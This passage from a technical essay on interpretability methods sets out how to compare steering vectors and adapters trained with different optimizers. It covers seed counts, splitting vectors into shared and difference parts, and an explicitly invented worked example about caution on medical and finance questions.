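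Steering vectors have no latent rotation, but comparing their raw coordinates can also exaggerate a difference. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) used a neural network to predict steering vectors for imitating an author's style. The predicted vectors had average cosine similarities of −0.03 to −0.05 with vectors extracted from activations in the usual way, about the same as unrelated vectors would have. Yet the two methods imitated style with comparable accuracy. The two kinds of vectors might use different features, or each vector might contain a small useful part and a large part that has little effect.

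A vector's effect on later activations helps to distinguish these cases. Sinii and colleagues found that as a vector's effect passes through Qwen, it soon becomes nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained at later layers. By the final layer, however, the average shifts produced by vectors from every layer except the last had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another, so vectors that looked unrelated where they were added had similar effects by the end of the network.

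### A test procedure

A comparison of two optimizers could proceed as follows.

1. Use the same base model, layer, data and starting parameters for every run. For adapters, this includes the random starting A. The seeds should change only the order of the training examples.
2. Tune each optimizer's learning rate separately, with the same number of trials, and choose by the loss on held-out examples of the training task. Choosing by behavior on other tasks would build the answer into the comparison.
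3. Compare the interventions at the same training loss, and again after scaling them to the same size.
4. Train at least five seeds per optimizer and use the differences between seeds as the floor.
5. Compare the parameters (v or BA), the shifts in later activations, and the behavior on prompts unlike the training data.
6. Split the interventions into a shared part and a part that depends on the optimizer, and test the two parts separately.

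Runs from different optimizers are hard to match on loss. If one optimizer fits faster, its matching checkpoint may come from the middle of its schedule, when the learning rate is still high and the parameters are noisy. A shorter run whose schedule ends at the target loss gives a cleaner comparison. The runs will also rarely match in both loss and size, and rescaling a vector changes its loss. A difference is more convincing if it appears both when loss is matched and when size is matched.

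Different seeds can give very different vectors, as Wang and colleagues found in five runs on one function. Behavior also varies between seeds. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) trained adapters to make models more or less honest and reported a typical standard deviation of 5 to 7 points over three seeds. With a standard deviation of 6 and three seeds per optimizer, two averages must differ by about 14 points to be distinguishable at the usual 5% level. With ten seeds per optimizer, a difference of about 6 points is enough.

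Using few seeds also limits what a comparison of cosines can show. Researchers can test whether the optimizer matters by shuffling the optimizer labels among the runs and checking how often a random split separates the vectors as well as the real one does. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect separation would occur one time in ten if the optimizer had no effect. With ten runs, there are 126 ways to form two groups of five, which lowers that chance to 1 in 126.

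The split in the last step is simple for steering vectors. Average each optimizer's vectors over the seeds, scale the two averages a and g to the same length, and take

shared part: s = (a + g)/2

difference: d = (a − g)/2

Then a = s + d and g = s − d. The two parts are perpendicular, because (a + g)·(a − g) = ‖a‖² − ‖g‖² = 0. Adding s or d alone to the original model tests each part, and separately adding a control vector of the same length as d provides a baseline. Differences between real activations, which Minder and colleagues use, make a better control than random vectors.

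For adapters, researchers can apply the same split to the average activation shifts at a later layer, then restore the original model's activation along one part at a time, as Blank and colleagues did with the direction their student model learned.

### A hypothetical vector, worked through

Suppose researchers want a steering vector that makes a model answer cautiously. Using only medical questions, they train five vectors with Adam and five with gradient descent. In this invented example, all ten reach the same training loss and have lengths close to 10. The average cosine similarity is 0.70 between two Adam vectors, 0.90 between two gradient descent vectors, and 0.50 between an Adam vector and a gradient descent vector.

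To interpret the 0.50, treat each vector as a consistent part plus noise that differs between seeds. If both optimizers had consistent parts in the same direction, the cosine between optimizers would be about

√(0.70 × 0.90) = 0.79

A cosine of 0.50 is well below this floor, so the optimizers do favor different directions. Averaging over the seeds removes most of the noise and raises the cosine to about 0.60. For vectors of length 10, the shared part s then has length 8.9 and the difference d has length 4.5.

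The researchers next measure how often the model answers cautiously on new medical questions and on questions about personal finance.

| Vector added | Medical questions | Finance questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% |
| Adam's average, s + d | 80% | 70% |
| Gradient descent's average, s − d | 80% | 40% |
| Shared part, s | 78% | 54% |
| Difference, d | 21% | 24% |
| Control vector as long as d | 20% | 11% |

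The shared part accounts for nearly all of the caution about medicine. The difference makes the model more cautious about finance but has no effect on medicine, so training on medical questions didn't determine it. The optimizer has therefore changed how much the vector uses a feature that matters outside the training data. The researchers could reasonably report s as evidence of how the model represents medical caution. They shouldn't present Adam's whole vector as the model's representation of caution, since gradient descent's vector fits the same data but raises caution about finance much less.

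Other results would have different meanings:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The cosine between optimizers is about 0.79 | The choice between these two optimizers has no detectable effect on the vector's direction |
| The cosine is 0.50, but later activations and behavior match | The vectors differ mainly along directions that later layers hardly use |
| Later activations differ, but behavior matches | The vectors may work through different features, or the test prompts may miss the difference |
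| Each full vector works, but s alone does not | The vectors have too little in common to support one reading of how the model represents caution |
| The vectors differ in behavior only before scaling to equal length | The optimizers mainly produced different strengths of the same intervention |

The second result is more likely if the gradient's entries are roughly Gaussian, and the worked example's result is more likely if a few coordinates dominate the gradient.

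With adapters, another possible result is that restoring the original activations along d leaves the two adapters' behavior as different as before. The difference would then lie outside their average shift, for example in which prompts each adapter responds to. Detecting this would require prompts that separate the possible features.
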